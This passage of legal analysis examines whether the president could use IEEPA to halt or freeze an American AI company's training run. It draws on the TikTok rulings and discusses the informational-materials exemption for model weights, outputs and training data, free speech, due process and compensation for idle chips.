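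Three people who made money from TikTok videos brought the *Marland* case in Philadelphia, and Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for them on 30 October. ASIL Insights (2021), a publication of the American Society of International Law, explains that the government described what it was prohibiting as "business-to-business transactions", but she considered the effect on the app, which Americans would no longer have been able to use to exchange informational materials. She accepted that some rules might burden such exchanges too slightly to count, but did not think this was a close case.

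Nichols extended his order to all five prohibitions on 7 December. His second opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used a different test from Beetlestone's. Under this test, a rule indirectly regulates something if controlling that thing is one of the rule's goals, even when the rule works by restricting something else. The exemption does not apply if the effect on information is only a by-product of another goal. Nichols identified the government's goals from the president's order and Commerce's internal memorandum, and gave little weight to the narrower account its lawyers offered in court. The government wanted to keep Americans' data out of China and Chinese propaganda out of the United States, and both goals concerned information crossing the border.

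He contrasted this with *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a businessman could not travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The government had restricted travel to deprive Cuba of hard currency and to make a political statement, so the effect on posters was incidental.

President Biden withdrew Trump's TikTok order in June 2021, and the government's appeals ended without a ruling. Congress addressed TikTok in a separate 2024 statute that did not depend on IEEPA. The two district court decisions do not bind other judges, and their tests could lead to different results in an AI case.

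### Model weights, outputs and training data

Bullock considered it uncertain whether sending model weights abroad would fall under the exemption, but there is a respectable argument that it would. Weights are a file of numbers that a developer can store on a disk or send over the internet, and Congress protected "any information" in any format. The list of protected formats includes CD-ROMs, which in 1994 often held software as well as text and pictures. A company could add that weights contain much that the model learned from books and articles, though in a form nobody can read directly.

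The government would reply that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, because they are useful only for running a model, whereas people buy a film to watch it. The few cases on software mostly favour the government. Casey and colleagues describe how an appeals court in 2011 upheld Amirnazmi's conviction for marketing a chemical-engineering program to Iranian organisations, despite his reliance on the exemption. In 2008 a court in Arizona upheld regulations that deny the exemption to software under export controls. The trial judge in the Tornado Cash case also refused to protect source code that people used to make cryptocurrency transactions, although the Fifth Circuit later reversed the judgment because the programs were not property.

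If weights do count, the government might still regain control of them by adding them to the export-control list. The Biden administration planned a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review. But listing weights would make an IEEPA order partly redundant, since the government could then restrict their export under the export-control statute itself.

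Outputs have a stronger claim to protection than weights. If a French customer asks a model for an essay, the essay it returns seems to be information. The government's best counterargument is an OFAC rule that excludes from protection materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". A model generates its answer only after the customer has subscribed and asked a question, so a subscription might be an unprotected service. The appeals court accepted the rule in Amirnazmi's case, where the program's results also depended on what the user entered.

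*TikTok Inc. v. Trump* weakens that answer. Nichols thought the OFAC rule went too far, because a restriction on a service that helps create information might be aimed at the information itself. The appeals court also ruled before *Loper Bright*, although that decision left earlier rulings in place. A court deciding the question afresh might well conclude that an essay counts as information whether somebody wrote it last year or a model produces it on request. This would be a serious problem for a licence requirement for foreign sales, because access to a model mostly means receiving its outputs.

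IEEPA also protects personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". Nichols applied this protection to TikTok because users usually paid each other nothing, and he did not count the app's own profits as a transfer of value. A paying customer who talks to a model has a weaker claim to this protection, since the fee goes to the company that provides the answers.

The exemption applies most clearly to training data. Congress wanted to protect materials such as books, newspapers and photographs, and most of these are finished before anyone trains on them. The president could not use IEEPA to stop Company B from importing a collection of French newspapers.

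That matters because training data might otherwise provide the foreign interest that Company B seems to lack. Foreign authors own the copyright in many of the texts used to train American models, just as foreign programmers own parts of Linux. A government lawyer could claim power over the use of those texts in Texas. But a rule that let Americans import foreign writing and forbade them to use it would resemble the old Treasury rules on Cuban publications that Congress passed the exemption to stop.

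### Whether the exemption covers training inside the country

The exemption protects only imports and exports. If Company A trains a model in Texas on data it already has, nothing crosses the border during the run. The government would therefore argue that the exemption does not apply to a halt, even if the finished weights would qualify as informational materials. It could rely on *Walsh*, where the court thought travel was too remote from the import of posters. Training is arguably more remote, because the weights the company wants to export do not yet exist.

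Company A would point out that the TikTok bans also applied to services inside the United States, such as hosting. It would compare its data centre to an American printing press and its model to a book. If a president closed the press to keep the book from reaching foreign readers, few judges would accept that the order regulated only the press. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok was already carrying videos across borders when the government acted, while a model in training is not yet serving anyone.

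Under the effects test in *Marland v. Trump*, the outcome would depend on how closely the halt was connected to a later loss of exports. A company would have a stronger case against the halt if it planned to sell the model worldwide next month than if it planned to keep it for its own researchers.

Under Nichols's test, the declaration that best satisfied section 1701's foreign-threat requirement could also bring the order under the exemption for informational materials. A president would probably declare that foreigners were trying to steal American weights or copy models through their outputs. The goal of the halt would then be to keep weights or outputs from going abroad, so if those are informational materials, the order would be indirectly regulating their export. A president could avoid this by declaring that the danger was an accident in an American data centre, but that threat has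 no obvious foreign source.

The government has an answer in the case of theft, because Congress wanted to protect trade in ideas and probably did not mean to protect thieves. A court could hold that preventing a theft does not regulate "exportation" in the ordinary sense. Distillation is harder to treat this way, because it uses answers that the company itself sends to its customers.

Even where the exemption for informational materials applies, it would not undo a freeze. Company A's right to export information would be of little use without electricity or access to its bank account. In 2025 the government defended its sanctions over the International Criminal Court partly by arguing that IEEPA does not let it prohibit the transmission of informational materials. The ACLU (2025), representing Americans who challenged the sanctions, did not regard this as a clear concession that its clients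 could speak freely.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects some computer code. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Bullock thinks the government would have a stronger case for restricting model weights, because they tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them. Bullock adds that the government can usually control unpublished commercial software without a serious free-speech objection, and developers keep the weights of most of their best models secret.

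A company could still argue that training creates something expressive, and the government would respond that it was regulating the use of chips. When a rule about conduct also affects speech, courts often ask whether the government has an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and whether the restriction goes no further than necessary. A halt intended to prevent cyberattacks might pass that test, but an order issued because officials disliked the model's political answers would face a much stricter one.

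The order's breadth would also matter. Casey and colleagues recount that President Trump also tried to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, in 2020. A federal judge in California blocked the ban because it probably restricted more speech than necessary, and suggested keeping the app off government devices instead. A developer would likewise propose better security or access restrictions instead of a halt.

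Designation also forbids outsiders to provide services to the company, which might prevent a university researcher from advising Company A on how to make its model safer. According to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), the court in *L.C. v. Trump* held that the sanctions over the International Criminal Court restrict speech based on its content, because they forbid speech only if it benefits a designated person. The researcher might win the right to give advice on this basis, but the company would still have to keep its chips off.

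### Due process and seizure

Company A is American, so it could rely on constitutional rights that many foreign targets lack. The government would have to tell it why its assets had been frozen and give it a fair chance to reply. In *Al Haramain*, OFAC gave a charity only one document explaining its reasons over four years, and the appeals court held that this violated due process. The charity still lost because the judges thought better notice would not have changed the result.

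An AI company might benefit more from a proper hearing than the target of a terrorism case would. Terrorism cases often depend on secret intelligence about where money went, and IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the target. A dispute over what a model can do would depend partly on tests that the AI company could repeat and challenge.

A judge might accept a surprise freeze on the weights more readily than one on the chips or the building, because a company could copy its weights to another country within hours. The court in KindHearts held that the freeze was an unreasonable seizure because OFAC could have asked a judge for a warrant first. If other courts followed that decision, the government would need to show a judge its evidence before freezing an American developer. That step might take only a day.

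### Compensation for idle property

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A freeze could be very expensive for an AI company because chips lose value quickly. If Company A owned $10 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for a year would cost it about $2 billion in straight-line depreciation, before counting lost sales.

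A company ordered to halt training would probably not recover its losses. Casey and colleagues report that courts have consistently rejected claims for compensation in IEEPA cases, even where a freeze closed a business, because the owner keeps title and the freeze is in principle temporary. Courts have also reasoned that people who deal with foreign governments know that a president may interrupt those dealings. That reasoning might apply to a company with a foreign sponsor, but it is less convincing for one whose only foreign link is a bank that bought part of its landlord's loan.

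An older case about a domestic industry would also help the government. In 1942 the government ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more urgent wartime work. The owners sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Company A could argue that the case shouldn't apply because the country was then fighting a world war. But even if a court agreed, the usual remedy would be money, and the training run could remain stopped.
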